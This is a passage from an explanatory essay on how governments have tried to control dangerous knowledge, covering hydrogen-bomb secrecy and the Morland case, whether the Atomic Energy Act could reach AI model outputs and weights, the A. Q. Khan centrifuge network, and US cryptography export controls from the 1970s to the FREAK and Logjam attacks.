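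Amateurs later drew up bomb designs too. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced one from public information, and the government classified it. Wellerstein criticizes Phillips and Rotow on the same grounds as the Livermore physicists, that a designer without experience of real tests has little basis for confidence that a design on paper will work. Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb, by contrast, has become the standard public one, partly because the attempt to censor it persuaded readers that it was right.

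### What did secrecy buy?

The scientists of 1945 thought that a country's main obstacle to building a bomb was industrial. In 1946 the State Department published a plan for international control that relied on physical control of nuclear materials rather than secrecy. The Livermore figures support the scientists' view. The designers needed about three person-years, whereas the laboratory's report estimated that a plant to make the bomb material would cost around $60 million, employ several hundred workers and cost some $10 million a year to run. The experiment did not cover how to get that material. Even full blueprints might have helped less than expected, because designers and engineers also depend on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice.

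The drafters of the 1946 Act expected useful weapons information to leak out through ordinary science if the law protected only finished applications, though they did not think a secret formula alone could protect the country. According to Secrecy News (2021), Bethe thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect". A country with reactors, money and physicists might still lack the idea behind the hydrogen bomb, and secrecy could then delay its work by years.

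The history of the hydrogen bomb gives this argument some support. France tested its first fission bomb in 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1968. China took the same step between 1964 and 1967. Neither had a published design to follow, so secrecy may have delayed France by several years, but it did not reliably delay every competent programme. Since Morland's article appeared, only India and North Korea have publicly claimed to have hydrogen bombs, joining the five countries that Warren counted. The weapon has spread much more slowly than his opinion would lead one to fear. The Livermore physicists suggested one reason: they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

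*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that Restricted Data may have succeeded indirectly, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and there are no widely publicised reports of a private group obtaining one. But treaties, alliances and controls on materials surely contributed over the same decades, and nobody can isolate the effect of the secrecy law.

During the war, the Manhattan Project also told its own workers only what their jobs required, and Quist reports that this rule caused a significant delay at least once. On balance, the evidence suggests that controlling materials did more than secrecy to limit the spread of fission bombs, and that secrecy was most useful against states that had the materials but lacked a particular idea. Secrecy added less protection against a small group that had neither, because the group could not have used the idea without the materials.

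### Could the Act reach AI models?

A language model can combine facts from thousands of public documents, which is close to what the government accused Morland of doing. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that produces instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data even if every fact came from public sources. If so, the government could seek an injunction before a developer released the model.

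In their view, if the developer hosts the model and filters its answers, perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret. If the developer publishes the weights and users can extract the information from them, all or part of the weights might be born secret.

The Act also requires intent to cause injury, or reason to believe the disclosure will cause it. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren largely inferred this from how harmful the information was. A court that followed him might treat a developer's public warnings about nuclear misuse as evidence against it, which would penalise companies for being candid about risk. Zhang and Henderson also argue that the federal Act might override state laws on the same subject, such as parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms.

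Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would apply the Act to such outputs. That seems too confident, because the only ruling in the government's favour came from a trial court, and the case ended before an appeal was decided. The magazine's objection that the Act bans disclosure even of generally available facts would also be stronger here, since a model trained on public web pages will contain many such facts. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told Congress in 1980 that the government could not take material that was once public and have it "rebottled as a secret".

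Mark and Scher consider extending the precedent by having Congress pass a new law to classify dangerous AI research itself. They think a court would treat this as a classic prior restraint and require the government to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Limits on releasing models might be easier to defend in court, because Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not model weights. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software.

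So far the government has again relied mainly on cooperation. Starting in April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, in the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, President Biden told the department to develop rapid tests of models for nuclear risk, including some that use Restricted Data. Such tests help because the born-secret rule keeps developers without clearances from checking a model's answers against the secret information.

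Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds, because smaller developers cannot rely on private conversations with officials. But they doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and they suggest concentrating on later steps in building a weapon. For nuclear weapons, the most obvious of these is getting the material.

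## How did controlled nuclear technology spread anyway?

A country that wants bomb material can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a plant that employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s engineers had a much smaller machine, the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Centrifuge plants use little electricity and can look like any other industrial building (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*).

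In the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify centrifuge technology, partly because it feared that a foreigner might obtain the designs, according to *Part 1* (2021), an archival account of what followed. A foreigner did copy the designs within about ten years.

### Khan's access

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined the Dutch engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment consortium. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, reports that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no official clearance for the plant, but his employers agreed to the visit and many later ones. Under the treaty that established Urenco, all three governments should have approved his access to the information there.

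Khan was meant to see only material marked confidential. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, citing a report by Dutch anti-nuclear activists, says he gained access to top-secret files on every aspect of the process. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges and left him unsupervised with them for 16 days. By then he had written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services, four months after India's first nuclear test.

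Dutch intelligence had begun watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. He stayed in enrichment work until October 1975 and left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

According to Laufer, American intelligence officials later twice talked the Dutch out of arresting Khan because they wanted to keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but he won his appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons. Even Urenco's other owners seem to have learned of the breach late. In January 1980 a British MP asked why the Dutch had taken four years to report it, according to Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament. The prime minister replied that she could not discuss the findings of a confidential Dutch inquiry.

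Stricter classification would not have helped much here. The secrecy rules already covered the designs, and Khan's employers ignored them.

### From buyer to seller

Pakistan started buying centrifuge components in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. A physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for electrical equipment to control the motors. Exporting countries had begun to coordinate their control lists after the Indian test, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the early lists concentrated on complete equipment, so Pakistan could order many of the parts separately.

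Governments later added catch-all clauses, which let officials require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect it will go to a weapons programme. These clauses depend on officials acting quickly. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, describes a Dutch supplier who sent centrifuge bearing parts to Pakistan in 2001. A court acquitted him because the government had not told him promptly that the clause applied.

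Khan's laboratory enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978. The United States cut off economic and military aid a year later, after its intelligence services learned of the plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan as an ally, and no meaningful sanctions followed.

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Khan was replacing his first centrifuges with a faster model, which left him with surplus parts, and he reportedly ordered twice as many components as the Pakistani programme needed. He began selling through many of the same channels he had used for buying. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services missed this change completely because they thought he was working only on Pakistan's own bomb.

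Starting in 1987, Khan's laboratory published technical papers containing information that the United States and Europe would normally have classified. In 1999 the Pakistani government advertised nuclear equipment for export, including gas centrifuges.

### What the customers received

Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. By 1995, Khan had reportedly shipped it more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies. The earliest were probably old stock that Pakistan no longer wanted. The first designs were incomplete, and Iran got fuller sets only in the mid-1990s, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*.

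Libya was a more hesitant customer at first. Khan offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear programmes. Libyan officials declined because they thought the technology too demanding for their industry. They bought information from him around 1990 and felt that they had overpaid. In 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2000 they received two centrifuges of a newer model and placed an order that grew to 10,000. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* estimates that the network had to make or buy around a million parts to fill that order. Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone.

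In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon. Laufer describes the documents as reportedly Chinese, with notes in the margins. One note that "Munir's bomb would be bigger" may refer to Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's rival nuclear agency.

North Korea is the least certain case. Khan went there at least 13 times and may have traded old centrifuges, drawings and technical data for help with missiles. He admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, which denied buying it. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

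Drawings were easier to move than machines. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records that Libya gave inspectors several versions of the centrifuge drawings on electronic media. Investigators also found digital weapon designs held by the network's Swiss associates. In 2008 the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread.

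### The BBC China

In late September 2003, American and British intelligence services discovered that the German freighter BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The German government and the shipping company agreed to help, and the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto after passing through the Suez Canal, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* and RUSI. Investigators found components for about 1,000 centrifuges.

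A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and its representatives later said they had believed the customer was in Dubai's oil and gas industry. The factory's first three shipments had reached Dubai, and this one, the fourth, was caught through intelligence work rather than a licensing check.

Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003. American officials said the seizure was one factor, though they had an interest in crediting their own operation. Libya's centrifuge equipment went to the United States in January 2004. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February, and President Musharraf soon pardoned him but kept him under house arrest.

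The Pakistani government maintained that Khan had acted without its knowledge. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology*, Khan accused the government of direct involvement in a letter he allegedly sent to his wife in 2003. He may have written the letter as insurance, so neither version is reliable evidence.

The network's remaining stock took longer to find. A shipment of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, months after inspections had begun there, and the Libyans reported it themselves. In September 2004 a raid on an engineering works in South Africa uncovered most of an enrichment plant that Libya had ordered. Somebody had allegedly sent a text message saying that "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", the Mail & Guardian (2006) reported when Germany began the first prosecution of a member of the network.

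### Why the same package gave different results

The dates below come from Laufer, Wood and colleagues and the IAEA.

| Country | Outside help | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan himself, with copied designs and a list of suppliers | Enriched uranium in April 1978 | Less than two years after Khan founded his laboratory |
| Iraq | Several German engineers | Tested a modified Urenco design in January 1991 | About three and a half years |
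| Iran | Drawings and parts from Khan's network | Made a minute quantity of low-enriched uranium in April 2006 | About 19 years |
| Libya | A foreign expert, then Khan's network | Tested a single centrifuge by October 2000, but had enriched no uranium by the end of 2003 | About two decades without a product |

Iran Watch reports that Iran did not successfully test a single centrifuge until the late 1990s, roughly ten years after it received the first drawings. Pakistan and Iraq moved faster, and both had people in the country who had worked with the European designs.

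In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge, or practised skill, is crucial to building a bomb. They distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy.

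Eugene Wigner expected the design work to be so simple that he advised Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos. In fact the laboratory grew to several thousand people, and a large number of them worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated, as the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. They concluded that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. A later generation would have the documents but would still have to repeat much of the original development.

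Their study is about bombs, but the centrifuge has a similar history. Jesse Beams, who later served on Breit's wartime committee, first separated isotopes with a centrifuge in 1934. His wartime project failed because nobody had perfected bearings that could survive the required speeds. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, introduced a reliable bearing. After the Soviets released him in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at Beams's university in Virginia. The United States found it worthwhile to recruit Zippe even though it was rich and had its own centrifuge experts.

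Libya fits this explanation only in part. It had a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992 and still could not produce a working centrifuge, so one skilled person was not enough without colleagues who could learn from him. But Libya also never had a complete set of the newer machines. The network had delivered no rotating parts by the time the programme ended, so even skilled engineers could not have run them. The 1997 delivery is a fairer test because it included 20 assembled machines, and Libya took about three years to test one successfully.

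Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts more weight on management. He counts 17 projects that had a firm political commitment to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, taking about 17 years. Money does not explain the difference, since the countries that failed had been richer per head at the start than those that succeeded. Hymans thinks many later programmes failed because political leaders overruled their scientists and promoted loyal people over competent ones. In Libya, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

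The effects of tacit knowledge and management are hard to separate in this record, because people learn practical skills by working together for years, and a leader who distrusts his engineers or keeps replacing them interrupts that learning. Hymans's sample is also small, and countries that began later often had less industry, even when they had more money.

### Did they need Khan at all?

Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can restrict. If he is right, supply controls have protected the world less than governments believe.

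*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Kemp estimates that a plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million. He also cites once-secret American and British government studies that reached similar conclusions about how accessible the technology was.

Kemp's main evidence comes from the history of about 20 centrifuge programmes, and he interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports Kemp's finding that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number at 14. On either count, more states developed the technology alone than with help. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and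 1980s.

The times in the table seem to count against Kemp, since Iran took 19 years even with Khan's drawings, but he claims only that states can build a centrifuge, whereas Hymans measures whether they finished a bomb. Kemp also accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions. Many of the states he counts, such as Italy and Sweden, were capable but never built weapons. The states that most wanted a bomb matter most here, and they were often less capable, so "nearly all states" is probably too strong for them.

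Hymans and Kemp agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hymans does not credit export controls with the slowdown either, because it had begun by the 1970s and inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s. Kemp would keep some controls because they limit access to high-performance machines and force a state to spend time solving problems it could otherwise pay someone to solve. But he thinks governments should put more effort into addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead states to want weapons.

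### What leaked and what still slowed the buyers

Khan left the Netherlands with his training, the drawings and the list of suppliers. Laufer considers the list more important than the technology itself, because Pakistan learned from it where to buy what it could not yet make. Classifying the drawings did not prevent those purchases, since the suppliers were ordinary businesses looking for customers.

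Materials remained a problem for Libya. It bought about two tonnes of uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges need, which was enough for a small pilot plant, but it had no facility to make more. Engineering caused most of Iran's delay, since Iran took a decade to get even one centrifuge working.

Detection also delayed Libya and Iran. Libya moved its centrifuges in April 2002 for security reasons, before it had completed any of the linked groups of machines that enrichment requires. Outsiders revealed Iran's programme in August 2002, and under diplomatic pressure Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 until January 2006. Wood and colleagues think remote sensing is unlikely to find a hidden centrifuge plant unless inspectors already know roughly where to look. Libya's imports were easier to find because they passed through factories, front companies and ports where an intelligence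 service could notice them. A state that followed Kemp's route and built everything at home would leave far fewer such traces.

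## Why did controls on cryptography give way?

Cryptography is the science of codes. An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, which is in effect a very large secret number. To read the message, an eavesdropper must find the key or a flaw in the method. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) did this work, along with intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones. If foreigners can buy better codes, the NSA can read less of what they send.

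American officials had no scarce material to control in cryptography, because anyone who gets a copy of an encryption program needs only a computer to use it. A country that steals centrifuge drawings, by contrast, still needs uranium, precision parts and years of engineering. The officials first tried to restrain the researchers and later tried to limit what companies could sell abroad.

### A letter about the arms rules

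In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports, based on interviews and a declassified NSA history, that the NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had used no secret material.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under the arms regulations for spreading "modern weapons technologies". Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

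Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and its staff had refused to tell him. He asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was legal, but saw a risk that prosecutors would treat a talk as an arms export. He told Hellman that the university would defend him but couldn't keep him out of jail if he was convicted. He also advised against letting the students speak, since a long court case would be harder on a new graduate than on a tenured professor. Hellman gave the talks while Merkle and Pohlig stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

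By then the ideas had spread. In August *Scientific American* had described RSA, a new encryption method by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The inventors offered a technical report to anybody who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's application for the government grant that later funded this work, but raised no objection because the wording was too general for its reviewers to see where the research might lead.

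### Two secrecy orders

The government had a stronger power over people who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent commissioner must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. Most orders cover work that is already secret. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that the Patent Office issued 243 orders in fiscal year 1979, 200 of them for applications that were already marked as classified when they arrived.

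George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had no such warning. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. The following April he received an order not to disclose the principles of his invention, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no explanation of the danger, no end date and no instructions for appealing.

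Davida told Congress that he first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waiting in his office overheard. He was supposed to name everyone who had received his technical report, but the department secretary might have sent it to anyone who asked. Newspapers covered the story, and the NSA had the order lifted in June. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print.

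Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order at about the same time for a cheap device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. Inman approved this order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt. After Nicolai protested publicly, the Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978. Inman remarked that the dispute had helped advertise the scrambler, since buyers could infer that it worked.

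The Act applied only to people who wanted a patent. Inman said Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal instead. An inventor who wanted to avoid censorship therefore had a reason to publish immediately. The NSA soon cut back its use of the Act. It set up a board of senior staff to review each proposed order, and by 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

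### Inman's case for restraint

Inman set out his argument in January 1979, in what he called an unprecedented public address by an NSA director. His main fears were that foreign governments might learn from published research that their codes were weak and replace them, and that American academics might independently discover and publish the principles behind the government's own cipher machines.

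The second fear was more serious because governments keep such machines for decades. Mitchel Wallerstein's study for the National Academies, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), notes that some equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War. The NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. Inman told Congress that outsiders had not yet found anything the government did not know, but he was worried about what they might find in the next ten years.

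Inman proposed that any new power should cover only a small core of critical information, that the government should have to prove its case to a judge, and that anybody who lost money should receive prompt compensation. These safeguards went well beyond those in the Invention Secrecy Act. But Inman also said he could not reveal the cases in which publication had already caused the agency to lose information, so the public could not judge how large the danger was.

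Davida replied that in computer science there was little difference between theory and application. With the new microprocessors, an engineer could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine very quickly. A rule that exempted basic research would therefore miss much of what the NSA feared, while a wider rule would cover large parts of mathematics. Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but he thought that leaving businesses without good encryption also threatened national security, because they now depended on computers.

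Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's own history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was reluctant to limit academic freedom.

### The voluntary review

No new law was in prospect, so the NSA turned to the universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not ask for security clearances, so its members could not examine the agency's evidence. They accepted as a working hypothesis that some publications could damage national security.

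In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The NSA's lawyers disagreed. The opinion was unclassified, but the group's public members still had no copy by mid-September 1980, as the House committee complained.

The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended trying a voluntary system. Authors would send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to follow its advice.

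Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, a substantial share of a field that produced fewer than 100 a year, so researchers were evidently willing to cooperate. It found a security problem in only two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. The NSA still worried that one "blockbuster" paper could matter more than dozens of harmless ones, and that its author might not submit it.

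Cryptographers lacked the shared enemy that had united physicists behind Breit's committee, and they could circulate their work before a journal printed it. MIT sent its results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment, so copies were already circulating when the agency began to read them. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers typically give many talks about a result before they submit it.

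The NSA had somewhat more influence through research funding. In 1980 it asked the National Science Foundation, which pays for much academic research, to let it take over funding for projects by Adleman and Rivest. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA would classify his work. The foundation eventually funded him, but required him to give it up to 60 days to review potentially classifiable results before publication. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version.

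The voluntary review lasted about ten years. Inman later said that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### Forty bits for export

The arms regulations remained the government's strongest tool, and they worked much better against companies than against professors. Encryption had been on the Munitions List since 1954, when its customers were almost all armies and diplomats. A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA for a technical assessment.

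By the 1990s ordinary software included encryption, and licensing each sale was impractical. In 1992 the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on a faster export review for mass-market programs. A company could expect a decision in 7 or 15 days if its program used one of two approved encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If an encryption method has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one after another. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. At a billion guesses a second, trying all of them takes about 18 minutes. The table gives the time for a complete search at that speed and at 90 billion guesses a second, the speed of a machine that the digital-rights group EFF built in 1998.

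| Key length | Possible keys | At 1 billion a second | At 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 3.3 days | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>22</sup> years | about 10<sup>20</sup> years |

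An earlier dispute concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed in the 1970s. The government adopted it for unclassified data, and banks used it widely. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs calls his statements misleading in light of the declassified history. Inman now says that the NSA wanted encryption good enough to protect companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break it.

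EFF's machine cost less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. EFF was a little lucky, because in that time the machine could try only about 18 quadrillion keys, a quarter of the total. Trying every key would take 9.3 days, and an average search would take half that. By 1998, then, a small non-profit group could break DES, which its designers had expected only a government to manage.

The 40-bit keys used in exported software were weak from the start. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape also made a 128-bit version for Americans, but it was enough trouble to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the 40-bit version.

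### PGP leaves the country

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear activist in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for email. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill seemed to threaten private encryption. A friend put copies on American computer networks, and users abroad soon had it too.

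In 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. He had not sent PGP to a foreign customer, so the government would have had to argue that making it available on a network in the United States amounted to export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. This left other programmers unsure whether they could safely do the same, so the investigation may have deterred some of them. But PGP stayed in circulation, and the investigation made it famous.

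Printed books were another way around the rules, because the government did not require a licence to export them. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later supporters legally carried printed code for a newer version to Europe, where more than 70 volunteers scanned and corrected it. Getting around the rule this way took them over 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work for one person, and anyone in the world could then download the result.

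The distinction between code on paper and code on disk was hard to defend, and Daniel Bernstein, Peter Junger and Philip Karn each challenged the controls in court, with mixed results. Large companies such as Netscape and Microsoft were less able to take risks, because they could not publish their main products as books and could lose licences and foreign sales if they defied the State Department.

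### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to allow strong encryption while keeping access for the police. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" (quoted in ACM 1994, a report from the computing society of that name). The program centred on the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for secure telephones.

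Clipper used an 80-bit key, far stronger than the export limit. Each chip also had its own permanent key, which the government split into halves held by two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the chip transmitted a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the conversation's key. Police with legal authority to tap the call could ask both agencies for their halves, combine them to recover the conversation's key, and decrypt the call.

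Supporters argued that the system would preserve existing wiretap powers without weakening the encryption for anyone else. But the government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not examine it freely. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. The scheme was also voluntary, so criminals could use other encryption.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the identifying block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could generate fake blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts, and then talk in strong encryption that the police could not unlock. The government could have fixed this flaw, but the chip also lacked customers, and that problem was harder to solve. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

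Officials then tried to make escrow a condition of export. Under rules that took effect at the end of 1996, a company could sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if it promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let authorities obtain users' keys. Two years later the government dropped this condition for 56-bit products.

### Foreign competitors and the retreat of 1996–2000

American firms complained that the rules were losing them business to foreign competitors. A control achieves little if buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers it does not cover, a problem known as foreign availability.

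The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) partly supported this complaint. Most members of its committee had security clearances and received secret briefings, unlike those of the 1980 Study Group. They concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the secret material. The committee found that controls had been reasonably effective for hardware, but that software crossed borders much more easily. The rules also weakened products sold inside the United States, it found, because many companies did not want to make separate domestic and export versions. It recommended relaxing the controls step by step rather than abolishing them, and making 56-bit DES easy to export.

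In 1999 a team led from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A count in December 1997 had found 656 products, so foreign supply was growing quickly. One author worked for Network Associates, the American company that then owned PGP and had an interest in looser rules. The survey is good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could find strong encryption, but weaker evidence about ordinary users, because it did not measure how many people bought each product. Most people used whatever came with their browser or office software, and American companies dominated those markets.

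The administration relaxed the controls in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the controls run by the Commerce Department. A department responsible for trade now issued the licences, although security agencies still had a say in them. The government also sought common limits with its allies through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to remove most of the restrictions.

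In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Controls remained for embargoed countries and some specialised products.

The survey and PGP had weakened the argument that the rules kept strong codes from foreigners, but both were known some years before the government gave up. Online shopping probably mattered more to the timing. By the late 1990s American banks, software companies and retailers wanted customers to trust the internet with their credit cards. This put them on Hellman's side of the argument, and they had more influence in Congress than the cryptographers of 1977 had.

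### Weak codes that outlived the rules

Programmers had built the export limits into the protocols that browsers and websites use to agree on a method of encryption. The browser listed the methods it supported and the server chose one, so a server capable of strong encryption could still connect to a foreign browser limited to weak encryption. After 2000 nobody needed the weak "export" options, but many servers continued to offer them.

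In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection could change the browser's request so that the server sent an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. Some browsers had asked for a strong key but accepted the weak one because of a programming error. (RSA keys are much weaker than a comparison with the table suggests, because an attacker can factor a number instead of trying every key.) Breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. At the time of disclosure, 36.7 per cent of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable. The NSA's public website also accepted export-grade keys.

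Two months later another group described Logjam, a similar attack on the method Diffie and Hellman had invented. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, and it affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do a week of calculation once and then break individual connections in about a minute.

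Bernstein, who sued over the export rules in the 1990s, blames the NSA for such failures. In a 2025 statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, he accuses the agency of causing "decades of security failures" by promoting a market for 40-bit and 512-bit codes. He is right that the export options would not have existed without the rules, but software makers and website owners had 15 years to remove them and share the responsibility. The percentages measure how many servers were vulnerable, and there is little public evidence of how often criminals or spies exploited the weakness.

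### What the delay was worth

The export controls were useful to the NSA for most of the 1990s, because most people had the weak version of encryption during those years. The agency benefited whenever a ministry, company or smuggler used a weak code because it came with the product. The controls are usually seen as a failure because strong encryption eventually became legal to export and PGP had spread abroad long before. That judgment holds an intelligence agency to the wrong standard, since the NSA did not need to stop every careful foreigner from using a strong code.

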